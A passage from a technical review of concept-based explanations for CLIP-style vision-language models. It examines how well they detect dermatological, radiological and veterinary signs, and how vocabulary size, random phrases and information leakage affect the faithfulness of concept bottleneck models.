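Real skin datasets rarely have outlines for individual concepts, so the researchers also created SynSkin, a set of more than 10,000 synthetic lesions with six colours and a mask for each. Colours are among the easiest concepts in dermatology to check, even for a layperson, so an accurate map of "dark brown" on a synthetic lesion is only weak evidence that the model could find an atypical pigment network on a real one.

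Another difficulty is that dermoscopic signs can overlap. For example, a blue-white veil can cover the same area as irregular dots. ViConEx-Med's training encourages the concept vectors to differ so that each concept draws on a different region, which suits separate patches of colour better than signs that overlap. Lucieri and colleagues had already ruled out one method for finding concepts because skin lesions can't be divided neatly into parts.

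In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) start with image regions and add the words afterwards. Their model, G-CBM, cuts training images into patches and passes each patch through a network separately. It then finds a small set of recurring patterns whose combinations reproduce the patches' features. For a new image, it matches the patches to these patterns, discards weak matches, and predicts the class from the rest. Because the network processes each patch separately, a match can't come from something elsewhere in the image, as CLIP's whole-image score can.

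G-CBM reached an AUROC of 0.96 on PH2 using 2 of its 10 patterns, and 0.92 on HAM10000 using an average of 3.8 of 9. The PH2 test set had only about 30 images, so the 0.96 is uncertain. Still, Hossain and colleagues found the model competitive with skin classifiers that use expert concept labels, which suggests that high classification accuracy doesn't require the dermatologists' vocabulary.

The explanations use names that people gave the patterns after the model had found them, such as "pigment-pattern-like" and "dark-lesion-like". A dermatologist can see exactly where the first pattern is, but she can't tell from the name whether the pigment network is typical or atypical, and those two findings point to opposite diagnoses.

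## Can the scoring model recognise specialist terms?

A dermatologist's term improves an explanation only if its concept score rises when the sign is present. For the signs on the seven-point checklist, general CLIP's scores are barely better than guessing. Models trained on medical images and text do better but are still often wrong. The most accurate detectors are trained on images in which specialists have labelled each sign, and CLIP was supposed to remove the expense of that labelling.

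### Why "atypical pigment network" is hard for CLIP

CLIP learns what a phrase looks like from web pictures and their captions. Patrício and colleagues say this works badly in medicine because the images differ from those in training (distribution shift) and the vocabulary is specialised.

People who post a picture of a mole rarely caption it "atypical pigment network". The separate words are common, but "network" usually appears with computers and "pigment" with paint, so the phrase's vector may have little to do with skin. Even medical collections contain few examples. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Derm1M*, report that only about 20,000 (0.13%) of the 15 million biomedical image-caption pairs in PMC-15M are related to skin. BiomedCLIP, one of the best-known CLIP-style medical models, was trained on that collection.

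The training task makes this worse. CLIP only has to pick out the true caption from the others in a batch, and if the other pictures show dogs and kitchens, recognising a mole is enough. Detecting whether the brown lines in the mole are evenly spaced would barely improve its performance, even though that spacing distinguishes a typical pigment network from an atypical one.

Dermoscopic images also look very different from web photographs. Many versions of CLIP shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which can blur thin lines.

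### General and medical models compared

*An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (Nie, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest comparison. It compares a new medical model, ConceptCLIP, with two general models (CLIP and SigLIP, a CLIP variant with a different training loss) and two medical ones (PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP). None of the models received any concept labels. The table gives each model's average AUROC over the concepts in each dataset, where 0.5 is chance level.

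| Scoring model | Derm7pt (dermoscopy) | SkinCon (skin photographs) | Blood cells | Breast ultrasound | Chest CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.536 | 0.639 | 0.563 | 0.453 | 0.516 |
| SigLIP | 0.578 | 0.678 | 0.568 | 0.520 | 0.525 |
| PMC-CLIP | 0.669 | 0.612 | 0.549 | 0.567 | 0.548 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.653 | 0.689 | 0.524 | 0.543 | 0.550 |
| ConceptCLIP | 0.686 | 0.722 | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.590 |

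CLIP does best on SkinCon, whose photographs look most like web pictures. It performs close to guessing on Derm7pt, whose concepts include the atypical pigment network, and slightly worse than guessing on breast ultrasound.

ConceptCLIP scores highest on every dataset. SigLIP is the fairest baseline because ConceptCLIP's image encoder started from its weights. The gain over SigLIP ranges from about 4 points on blood cells to 14 on breast ultrasound. But an AUROC of 0.686 still means that in nearly a third of comparisons, a lesion without the sign scores higher than a lesion with it. Medical training also doesn't always help, since PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP did worse on blood cells than the two general models.

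MONET, a dermatology-only model, gives stronger results on skin. The Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes it as a concept retriever that connects images of skin diseases to medical terms. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford trained it on 105,550 image-text pairs from research articles and textbooks. They tested it on the 21 SkinCon concepts with at least 30 positive examples. Its mean AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for OpenAI's CLIP. It scored above 0.7 on 19 of the 21 concepts, while CLIP did so on 9.

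MONET's developers show good matches for terms including "erythema" (redness), "bulla" (a large blister), "pustule" and "ulcer". These features are conspicuous, and their names appear in many captions. SkinCon can't show how well MONET recognises a feature as fine as a pigment network.

### From a ranking to a yes or no

An AUROC measures only how well a model ranks images. An explanation usually has to state whether the sign is present, and a model that ranks images fairly well can still do this badly if its cut-off is wrong.

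*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2025) evaluates these yes-or-no answers on PH2's eight dermoscopic concepts and on 29 features of white blood cells, such as cell size and the shape of the nucleus. The table gives accuracy and F1, in percent. The last two rows are detectors the researchers trained.

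| Method | PH2 accuracy | PH2 F1 | Blood cells accuracy | Blood cells F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.6 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 41.4 |
| SigLIP | 61.3 | 24.8 | 58.1 | 4.6 |
| BiomedCLIP | 61.6 | 43.8 | 55.5 | 12.2 |
| ConceptCLIP | 58.8 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 26.3 |
| Detector trained on class-level estimates | 74.5 | 69.0 | 90.2 | 79.0 |
| Detector trained on concept labels | 84.4 | 75.4 | 95.3 | 88.8 |

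On blood cells, SigLIP has the best accuracy of the four untrained models but by far the worst F1, so it evidently missed almost all the features that were present. ConceptCLIP was the best at ranking images in its developers' tests, but it does worse than BiomedCLIP on PH2.

Patrício and colleagues had two language models diagnose melanoma from a list of detected concepts, and their results support the same conclusion. When BiomedCLIP detected the concepts, the language models had balanced accuracies of only 44% and 46% on Derm7pt, which is worse than guessing.

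The blood cell results also suggest that CLIP lacks a link from the right phrase to the right direction in its image-vector space. A detector trained on labels is right 95% of the time, so the features are visible in the images. Nie and colleagues also built a concept bottleneck model on CLIP that told types of blood cell apart with an AUROC of 0.959, although CLIP's concept scores averaged 0.563. CLIP's image vectors must therefore contain a good deal of information about the cells. The three main remedies each supply the missing link in a different way, as the example of "atypical pigment network" shows.

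### Training on specialist pairs

The most thorough remedy is to repeat CLIP's training on images and text from the field, so that specialist terms appear in captions of the lesions they describe. If every picture in a batch shows a skin lesion, recognising a lesion isn't enough to match a picture to its caption, so training pushes the model to learn finer differences.

*Derm1M* shows how much work this takes. Yan and colleagues collected 51,309 YouTube videos, about 567,000 research articles, nearly 50,000 forum posts and 68 educational documents. They used one program to transcribe the narration and another to pick out frames showing skin. GPT-4o corrected misheard medical terms, and the team sorted the remaining images into clusters that people inspected. Four experts drew up a classification of 128 skin conditions, which a language model then extended to 371.

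The result is 1,029,761 image-text pairs but only 403,563 images, because every image appears with at least two texts. For 222,635 of the images, a third text lists visual concepts from a standard set of 130. Yan and colleagues report that DermLIP, the family of models they trained on these pairs, outperforms earlier models at identifying both diseases and clinical concepts.

Even models for the same field differ in design. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* describes MONET's image encoder as a large CLIP encoder trained on dermatology images, while one version of DermLIP uses PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical literature, as its text encoder. Such an encoder is trained on text that uses "pigment network" in its medical sense before it is trained with any images.

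However, captions don't always match their images. In *Derm1M*, a video frame is paired with the words spoken around the time it was on screen, and the narrator may be describing a sign that appears in another frame. The concept texts come from the same words, so any errors carry over to them.

ConceptCLIP has a similar weakness. Nie and colleagues used a program to find terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a standard medical vocabulary, in 23 million captions. They then trained the model to match each term with regions of the image, as well as the whole caption with the whole image. Matching terms with regions should help with signs that occupy part of a lesion, and using the regional information did improve concept detection. But a caption can also mention a treatment or a symptom, which no region of the image shows.

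The evidence that specialist pairs help with "atypical pigment network" is indirect. The average AUROC across all Derm7pt concepts rises from 0.536 with CLIP to between 0.653 and 0.686 with the three medical models. Nie and colleagues don't report results for each concept, so a conspicuous sign such as the blue-white veil could account for much of the rise.

### Learning a detector from labelled images

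Someone who needs only a few terms can skip the captions and label images instead. In the simplest version, a dermatologist sorts some lesions by whether they have an atypical network. One then averages the image vectors of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{with sign}} E(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{without sign}} E(x)$$

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of images in the two groups. The score for a new lesion is E(x) · v, so v replaces the phrase's vector T(t). The words "atypical pigment network" are now only a label, and their meaning comes entirely from the dermatologist's choices. Like the concept activation vectors described earlier, v may point towards melanoma in general.

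Training on concept labels doesn't always work better than training on captions. MONET's developers also trained a ResNet-50 on SkinCon's concept labels. Its mean AUROC was 0.692, the same as CLIP's and well below MONET's. With so few images per concept, a network can easily learn accidental features of the examples.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tried to avoid labelling individual images by using only an estimate of how common each sign is in each disease. For the atypical pigment network in melanoma, the estimate is 97%. During training, the program randomly labels the sign "present" in each melanoma with a probability of 97%. It also pushes the model's average prediction over all melanomas towards 0.97. The average prediction for this sign was 0.97 with that push and 0.00 without it.

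The close match doesn't show that the neural network can detect the sign. A neural network that recognised melanoma and then reported an atypical pigment network in almost every case would match the estimate just as well. Telling which moles have an atypical pigment network is harder, because about half of PH2's moles have one and an estimate of 50% doesn't identify which.

This is also one of the few methods with a published result for the term itself. Its F1 was 61.1% for "atypical pigment network" and 47.6% for "irregular dots and globules". For comparison, a program that reported an atypical network in all 200 PH2 images would have an F1 of about 73%, because 116 of them have one. This assumes that F1 treats the atypical network as the positive finding.

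These errors carried over to the diagnosis. A concept bottleneck model using the estimated concepts had a class F1 of 45.2% on PH2, compared with 77.1% when the researchers trained it on real concept labels. An alternative classifier that selects the most informative concepts one at a time, and can therefore skip the unreliable ones, reached 87.5%. If it skips the atypical network, however, its explanation leaves out one of the three major signs on the dermatologists' checklist.

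### Paraphrasing the term

The easiest remedy is to replace the specialist term with words that were probably in CLIP's training data, such as "a grid of brown lines with uneven thickness and spacing". This needs no training or labels, and a patient can understand the explanation.

The weak point of the paraphrase is the word "uneven". A typical network is also a grid of brown lines, so the paraphrase may score highly for both kinds of network. Scoring the opposite description as well and taking the difference can reduce this problem. Here is an example with invented scores.

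| Lesion | "uneven brown lines" | "even brown lines" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Typical network | 0.28 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| No network | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

With a cut-off of 0.25 on the first phrase alone, the program would report an atypical network in the second lesion, which has a typical one. The difference between the phrases' scores separates the first two lesions because it largely cancels out what the phrases have in common, here the brown lines. But the third lesion also has a small positive difference, so the program needs both a high score to establish that there is a network and a positive difference to call it atypical. This assumes that CLIP's vectors for "even" and "uneven" differ in a way that matches the images, which only tests on labelled lesions can confirm.

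There is little published evidence for paraphrasing. In the melanoma experiments described earlier, ChatGPT's descriptions gave about the same class accuracy as the experts' terms, and nobody measured concept accuracy. Paraphrasing can also make the explanation misleading. If the program scores "uneven brown lines" but prints "atypical pigment network", a dermatologist will assume that the program has made a judgement that it hasn't made.

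### Chest X-rays

Radiologists have a similar vocabulary for chest X-rays, with terms such as "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and "cavitation" (a hollow space in the lung). Nie and colleagues scored such terms on X-rays of healthy people and people with tuberculosis. Cavitation, consolidation and swollen lymph nodes scored higher in the tuberculosis group, while "clear lung fields" scored higher in the healthy group.

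This agrees with medical knowledge, but as with the melanoma classifiers, the scores may reflect the disease and not its signs. Comparing tuberculosis patients who have cavities with those who don't would be a better test.

The choice of images affects the result too. With images from one dataset, the most relevant concepts for pneumonia were consolidation, infiltrates, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and effusion (fluid around the lung). When the researchers added images from other hospitals, "opacities" replaced effusion, and the list more closely matched the concepts radiologists had recorded.

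Nahiduzzaman and colleagues used a language model to estimate how common each of 29 radiological concepts is in four groups: healthy people and patients with COVID-19, pneumonia or tuberculosis. Their best concept-based classifier had a class F1 of 84.3%, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary network. The dataset has no concept labels, so the experiment can't show whether the reported signs were in the X-rays.

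### Pain in sheep

The clearest test of whether clinical terms have any effect comes from a study of pain in sheep. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built the Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale into a classifier that sorts photographs into no pain, moderate pain and severe pain. The scale lists changes in the eyes, ears and nose that trained observers use to judge pain.

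In the first design, a network turned each part of the face into a vector of image features. The model compared this vector with CLIP's text vectors for four clinical phrases about that part, then added a weighted average of the text vectors to the image features. The weights seemed to show which phrase fitted the ear or the eye, so they looked like a natural explanation.

The researchers then removed one phrase at a time and recomputed the prediction. The logit barely changed, by about 0.0001. Each of the four phrases had a weight close to 0.25, so the model added almost the same average to every image. This happened because the image features alone were enough to predict pain.

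To remove the shortcut, they built a second design in which the classifier receives only eight concept scores, one for each state of an ear, eye or nose, such as "ear rotated". They also trained these scores on labels for 1,941 individual face parts. Agreement with the pain labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.524, compared with 0.578 for the first design and 0.609 for a plain network without concepts.

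Making the classifier predict only from eight numbers named after clinical signs did not ensure that the numbers matched their names. When the researchers kept this design but left out the labels for face parts, kappa stayed about the same, at 0.528, but concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%.

Even the 80.1% is below the 86.9% accuracy that would come from always naming the most common state of each part. The results for individual signs are more informative.

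| Sign | Labelled examples | Share correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ear flat (normal) | 762 | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 34 | 32.4% |
| Eye open (normal) | 629 | 97.5% |
| Eye partly closed | 104 | 58.7% |
| Nose shallow U (normal) | 296 | 24.3% |
| Nose shallow V | 35 | 37.1% |
| Nose extended V | 1 | 0% |

The model recognises a steadily smaller share of the signs of pain that have fewer examples. Its reports of a partly closed eye are fairly reliable. It found about 61 of the 104 partly closed eyes and wrongly reported about 16 of the 629 open eyes as partly closed, so roughly four in five of its reports were right.

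There was also a trade-off between identifying the signs accurately and predicting pain accurately. The model mixes information between neighbouring parts of the face before it scores them. Without this mixing, concept accuracy rose to 91.1%, but kappa for the pain predictions fell to 0.446. Mixing helps the model to judge the whole face, but it also means that the "eye" score partly describes the ears.

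A scoring model may not recognise a sign that is rare in the training images, as happened with the nose. An extended V, the most severe state of the nose, occurs once in the dataset. In a sample of 12 test images, the model reported it for 6 of the 11 noses, all of which were relaxed, and each time counted it as evidence that the sheep was *not* in pain. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that the score had picked up some other feature that is common in pain-free sheep. That feature helped the prediction, but a farmer who knew the scale would have read the explanation as a sign of severe pain.

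## How large and how specific should the vocabulary be?

A dermatologist can read a list of ten phrases in a minute, but the list may lack the sign that matters for a particular lesion. A list of 5,000 phrases probably includes the sign, along with a dozen near-synonyms. But with that many phrases, a classifier can predict the right class even when the phrases' scores are unrelated to their meanings. The main experiments on this trade-off used bird images, everyday photographs and videos, so their numbers may not apply to skin lesions.

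### What a short list loses

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of shortening the vocabulary of a model called MM-CBM. MM-CBM computes one set of concept scores from the image and another from the class name, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds up the five largest products. It has no last layer with fixed weights.

For the 200 bird species, the full list had 370 phrases. The researchers retrained the model on shorter lists, using either the phrases with the highest average score across the class names or phrases picked at random from the full list. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly (class accuracy) and the percentage in which an object detector found at least one listed concept (coverage).

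| Phrases kept | Accuracy, top-ranked | Accuracy, random pick | Coverage, top-ranked | Coverage, random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.6 | 10.9 | 44.8 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 58.9 | 46.6 |
| 200 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| 300 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 88.6 | 94.2 |
| 370 (all) | 76.5 | 76.5 | – | – |

With the 50 top-ranked phrases, the detector found no listed concept in more than half of the bird photographs. Choosing the phrases well helped a great deal in lists of this length, but random lists did better at 200 phrases or more. Shi and colleagues link this to the random lists' better coverage.

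On ImageNet, accuracy levelled off as the vocabulary grew. It was 69.3% with the top 500 phrases, 80.4% with 2,000 and 81.7% with all 4,751, so the last 2,751 phrases added little more than 1 point. On birds, the last 70 phrases added 5.7 points. Many bird species differ only in small details, so a missing attribute lowers accuracy more there. Melanomas and moles also differ in small details, so the bird result is the better guide for a medical vocabulary.

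### Why enough words carry the whole image

Longer lists improve coverage, but they also allow more information leakage, where concept scores carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' meanings. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) shows a CBM that classified a photograph of a cat partly from "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". The score for "side doors" depends on the whole image vector, and if it happens to be slightly higher for cats than for dogs, training can give it a weight.

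A single irrelevant score carries little information about an image, but enough of them together determine the image's whole vector. Suppose vectors had only two coordinates and the vocabulary contained two irrelevant words, "teapot" with the vector (1, 0) and "loud" with the vector (0.6, 0.8). All vectors here have length 1, so each score, which is the cosine between the image and the word, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. An image with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 for "teapot" and (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96 for "loud".

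Anyone who knows the two scores can work back to the image vector. Its first coordinate is the "teapot" score, 0.8, and its second is (0.96 − 0.6 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.6. A linear classifier on the scores can therefore reproduce any linear classifier on the image vector. Suppose the original classifier's total for melanoma is −1 times the first coordinate plus 2 times the second, which is 0.4 for this image. Weights of −2.5 for "teapot" and 2.5 for "loud" give the same total for every image, and here

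$$-2.5 \times 0.80 + 2.5 \times 0.96 = 0.4$$

The diagnosis is just as accurate as before, and the explanation is that the lesion looks loud and unlike a teapot. "Teapot" alone would not be enough to distinguish images with the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), because both score 0.8 for it.

CLIP ViT-B/32 image vectors have 512 coordinates, so by the same reasoning, 512 phrases with linearly independent vectors are enough. This reasoning also explains Schmalwasser and colleagues' result about random directions.

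Shorter lists also leak information. Projecting an image vector onto K random directions out of 512 keeps, on average, K/512 of its squared length, which is one eighth for 64 phrases. The projection shrinks the distances between images by roughly the same factor, so classes that were far apart mostly stay apart, and the last layer can compensate for the shrinkage with larger weights.

Synonyms add little to this count, because "brown wings" and "wings that are brown" have almost parallel vectors. Removing duplicates makes a list easier to read but doesn't prevent leakage. If anything, a list without duplicates carries more of the image vector per phrase.

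### Random words as a baseline

If the words matter only as directions, random words should work about as well as sensible ones once the list is long enough. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the bird photographs by comparing attributes from GPT-3 with nonsense phrases of one to five random English words. The two lists gave the same accuracy with 512 phrases. The random phrases were still competitive with 256, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

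Phrases made of a random colour and "wings", such as "red wings", did worse than random words in a long list, presumably because their vectors are so similar that they capture only part of the image vector. In a short list, they did better than random words. The meaning of the phrases helped only when there were too few of them to capture the image vector through their number alone.

Wang and Paschke similarly compared random dictionary phrases with LaBo's selection on five datasets. The table gives class accuracy in percent.

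| Dataset | Phrases | Random phrases | LaBo's phrases | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 71.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 75.3 |

Sensible phrases raised accuracy by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so a reported accuracy of 91% on CIFAR-10 is almost no evidence about the quality of a vocabulary. On birds, they raised accuracy by 13 points. That gain doesn't prove that the concept scores are well grounded, because phrases about birds may just point in directions that separate birds better.

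The bird result is hard to reconcile with the finding that random words matched GPT-3's attributes at 512 and stayed close at 256, because both groups used the same version of CLIP. The length of training may explain the difference, since Yan and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 passes through the data. Text vectors all lie in a fairly narrow region of CLIP's space, so recovering the image from them can take large, finely balanced weights that a shorter training run may not find.

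*Waffling around for Performance* is often cited alongside these results, but it tests classifiers that need no training. These classifiers compare an image with prompts such as "waffle, which has a round shape", averaging over several GPT-3 descriptions per class. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") or random characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.3% for plain CLIP, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random ones.

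Every prompt still contained the class name, so CLIP could recognise a waffle from the word "waffle", and the result does not depend on the number of dimensions. The experiment undermines the explanation, because if a system reports that it recognised the waffle by its round shape, but "foot loud" would have worked equally well, the shape does not explain the recognition. Roth and colleagues think the gain comes mainly from averaging over varied prompts. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description for each class.

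A broad category helped more than the detailed descriptions. Adding a word like "food" or "breed" to the plain prompt raised average accuracy to 59.0%, partly because it clarifies whether "boxer" means a dog or an athlete. On satellite images, adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%. More specific wording therefore isn't always better, at least when CLIP also has the class name.

### Limiting the concepts per decision

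One response to leakage is to shorten the vocabulary. Yan and colleagues trained a small set of directions to separate the classes, kept them close to the region where CLIP's text vectors lie, and replaced each direction with the nearest GPT-3 attribute. With 32 attributes for 200 bird species, accuracy was 60.3%. In their tests, LaBo reached 62.6% with 400 phrases, and CLIP's scores for the 312 human-written attributes gave 52.6%.

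A list of 32 attributes is easy to read, but each decision may still depend on all of them. The VLG-CBM paper therefore proposed counting the concepts used to predict each class, a measure called the number of effective concepts. Shi and colleagues compared five methods with this number set to 5, using an older version of CLIP. The table gives class accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | ImageNet |
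|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' short list | 53.7 | 14.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| LaBo | 78.7 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 24.3 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues' CBM | 84.1 | 56.5 | 31.4 | 52.9 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 65.7 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| MM-CBM | 88.7 | 66.3 | 58.8 | 70.5 |

The method with the shortest list did worst by far. Limiting each species to 5 of 32 shared attributes leaves too little information to distinguish it from the other 199. VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector, did much better. A long list from which each class uses a few phrases therefore seems better than a short list that every class uses in full.

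MM-CBM's results aren't quite comparable with the others because it picks the five largest products separately for each image, whereas a CBM with a fixed last layer has to use the same few concepts for every image of a class. This difference may account for some of MM-CBM's lead on ImageNet.

Limiting each class to five phrases makes leakage harder, because five random directions retain only about 1% of the squared length of a 512-coordinate vector. Leakage is still possible because each class can use a different five, and training can search thousands of phrases for the five that happen to separate that class best.

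Wang and Paschke limit the concepts by splitting the decision into steps. For example, their model first separates animals from vehicles, then one group of animals from another. Each step has its own short list of concepts, so the model can't use "side doors" to tell a cat from a dog. They argue that with random phrases, each step needs about as many phrases as the image vector has coordinates, so a tree with m steps needs m times as many as an ordinary CBM. On CIFAR-10, random phrases gave 76.5% accuracy in the tree and 89.2% in the ordinary model, while sensible phrases gave 91.6%.

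The accuracy with random phrases is still uncomfortably high for a task with ten classes. The tree also used about 109 concepts per bird class, far too many for a readable explanation. Keeping phrases in the right branch doesn't ensure that they match the image, either. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, one of the leading concepts was "orange streaks", which the photograph didn't show.

How many concepts people can handle depends on the task. To judge one explanation, they need only the top few. Shi and colleagues showed participants the top five for each image, and participants preferred MM-CBM's explanations more often than those of SpLiCE, an earlier method. Both methods showed five concepts, so the study didn't test whether ten would be too many. Auditing the whole vocabulary is much more work. Checking only the wording of the 4,751 phrases for ImageNet would take about 13 hours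 at ten seconds a phrase.

### Pruning and merging

We can try to shorten a long list of concepts without losing much. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with its method GRACE, which rewrites the vector of an image or video as a weighted mix of concept vectors. GRACE first computes the cosine between the video and each phrase. A small network then lowers the scores of less relevant phrases, and the results become weights that add up to 1. Training only requires the mix to preserve how similar the videos are to one another, not to equal the original vector.

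Their pruning method first asks how many directions the list really covers. It computes the singular values s₁, s₂, … of the table of concept vectors, which measure how far the vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions, largest first. It then finds the smallest k for which

$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_k^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,\big(s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_K^2\big)$$

K is the number of phrases, and τ is the share of the spread to keep. Finally, it picks k phrases one at a time, always choosing the one whose vector is least covered by the phrases already picked.

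Peirone and colleagues tested the lists on 610 pairs of videos that people had rated for similarity in location, main action and other respects. For each pair, they compared the two videos' concept weights. The table gives the rank correlation between these comparisons and the human ratings, multiplied by 100, so a score of 100 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order.

| Vocabulary | Phrases | Rank correlation |
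|---|---|---|
| Frequent verbs and nouns from captions | 2,139 | 56.3 |
| The same, pruned with τ = 0.9 | 343 | 51.4 |
| The same, pruned with τ = 0.5 | 79 | 42.1 |
| Verbs and nouns merged into groups | 700 | 51.0 |
| List written by the language model GPT-5.4 | 414 | 52.3 |

The paper's conclusion that the list can shrink heavily without significant loss is too strong. The list of 343 kept 90% of the spread but lost all of the method's advantage over the underlying video model, which scored 51.7 without any concepts. The list of 79 lost a quarter of the correlation. The pruning uses only the phrases' vectors, not the videos, so it favours phrases that are unlike the others, whether or not they help describe anything.

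They also report that the 50 largest weights accounted for 73% of the total with the full list and 99% with the pruned list of 343 phrases. Some of that rise is automatic, because 50 phrases are 2% of the full list and 15% of the pruned one.

The merged list combined "brush", "clean", "dust", "mop", "sanitize" and "scrub" into a single concept, "clean", and did slightly worse than a pruned list half its length. The task was to judge whether two videos show the same action, and the difference between mopping and brushing matters for that. On another task, picking the clip that fits a sentence from five different videos, merging lowered the score by less than a point (81.4% against 82.1%). Merging would seriously harm melanoma classification if it combined "typical pigment network" and "atypical pigment network" into "pigment network".

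Long general lists contain many similar phrases that could be merged. When Peirone and colleagues grouped 15,000 phrases from web captions by similarity, they got 120 clusters with a median size of about 110. One cluster held "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". The 25 leading concepts for a typical class came from 16 clusters when a small network reduced the influence of less relevant phrases, and from only 9 without it.

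### General and specialised lists

A general list saves work because one vocabulary serves every task. Peirone and colleagues tested how much the list's source matters by training GRACE on ImageNet images twice, once with 18,490 phrases from captions of ImageNet pictures and once with the 15,000 from web captions. The ImageNet phrases gave slightly higher accuracy on ImageNet (48.0% against 47.4%) and food (62.7% against 61.6%). The gap was wider on flowers (32.1% against 25.1%), but it almost vanished when they also used captions in training. They call the method robust to the choice of vocabulary, which seems fair for two general lists of similar size.

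Using a concept list written for the task is a bigger change. The best-known comparison uses EXPLAIN-R, from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (2025), which replaces CLIP's image vector with a combination of concepts evident in the image. It chooses the concepts by counting phrases in captions written by another model. The table, from Peirone and colleagues' results, shows what percentage of the time a classifier using the rebuilt vectors agreed with one using CLIP's original vectors.

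| Method | Vocabulary | Trained on | ImageNet | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN-R | General | ImageNet | 50.2 | 16.6 | 45.8 |
| EXPLAIN-R | Target-specific | Each dataset | 53.4 | 37.7 | 63.6 |
| EXPLAIN-R with CLIP scores | General | ImageNet | 67.7 | 35.0 | 61.0 |
| GRACE | General | ImageNet | 60.2 | 41.8 | 66.8 |

With target-specific lists, agreement more than doubled on flowers and rose by 18 points on food. But those runs also used the target dataset for training, so the vocabulary can't account for all of the gain, and the third row suggests that it accounts for rather little. There, Peirone and colleagues kept the general list and replaced the captions with CLIP's scores, and this alone closed most of the gap. GRACE, also with a general list, did better than the target-specific runs on all three datasets.

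Results on matching pictures to captions also suggest that training accounts for much of the target-specific version's performance. On the Flickr30k dataset, this version ranked a correct caption first for 74.5% of pictures, compared with 67.2% for CLIP itself. An explanation of CLIP's vectors shouldn't outperform CLIP, so the extra training evidently taught the model something about these captions that CLIP's vectors don't provide on their own.

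General lists still seem to fail on fine distinctions. Shi and colleagues trained MM-CBM once on web images with a general list of 15,000 concepts, then tested it on several tasks without further training. It came within about 5 points of CLIP on textures (50.2% against 55.3%) but fell 26 points short on birds (36.3% against 62.3%). They suspect that the list lacks the attributes that distinguish similar species. With 370 phrases written for birds and training on bird photographs, the model reached 75.0%, compared with 84.5% for a linear probe. Because the phrases and the training images both changed, we again can't tell how much each contributed, but a list of 15,000 phrases can clearly still lack the ones a task needs.

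### Erasing the whole list

For a post-hoc explanation, class accuracy can't show whether the list is too poor, because it doesn't depend on the list. Canizales and colleagues' definitions lead to a more direct test. To erase a concept, they change the image's vector so that its cosine with the concept's vector becomes 0. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of concepts for which the prediction stays the same when they erase every other concept on the list. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set for which the prediction changes when they erase only that set. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction.

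If the prediction stays the same when every concept on the list is erased at once, the empty set is already sufficient, and the classifier can reach its answer without any of the listed concepts. Canizales and colleagues also assume that restoring a concept never turns a prediction away from the original class. Under that assumption, no part of the list can yield a contrastive explanation either. For example, if a classifier labels 100 lesions as melanoma and 80 keep the label after all ten dermoscopic concepts on the list are erased, the list is too poor to explain those 80 diagnoses.

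The test can mislead for a class that the classifier predicts by default. A classifier may predict "mole" when little information is left, so images of moles would keep their label even if the concept list were perfect. It is safer to examine each class separately.

Surviving predictions show that a list is too poor, but a list can also change most predictions without being faithful. One of the three erasure methods picks the vector closest to the original that is perpendicular to every erased concept. If the list contains 512 phrases with independent vectors in a 512-coordinate space, the only such vector is zero, so the image is erased completely and most predictions change, even if the phrases were chosen at random.

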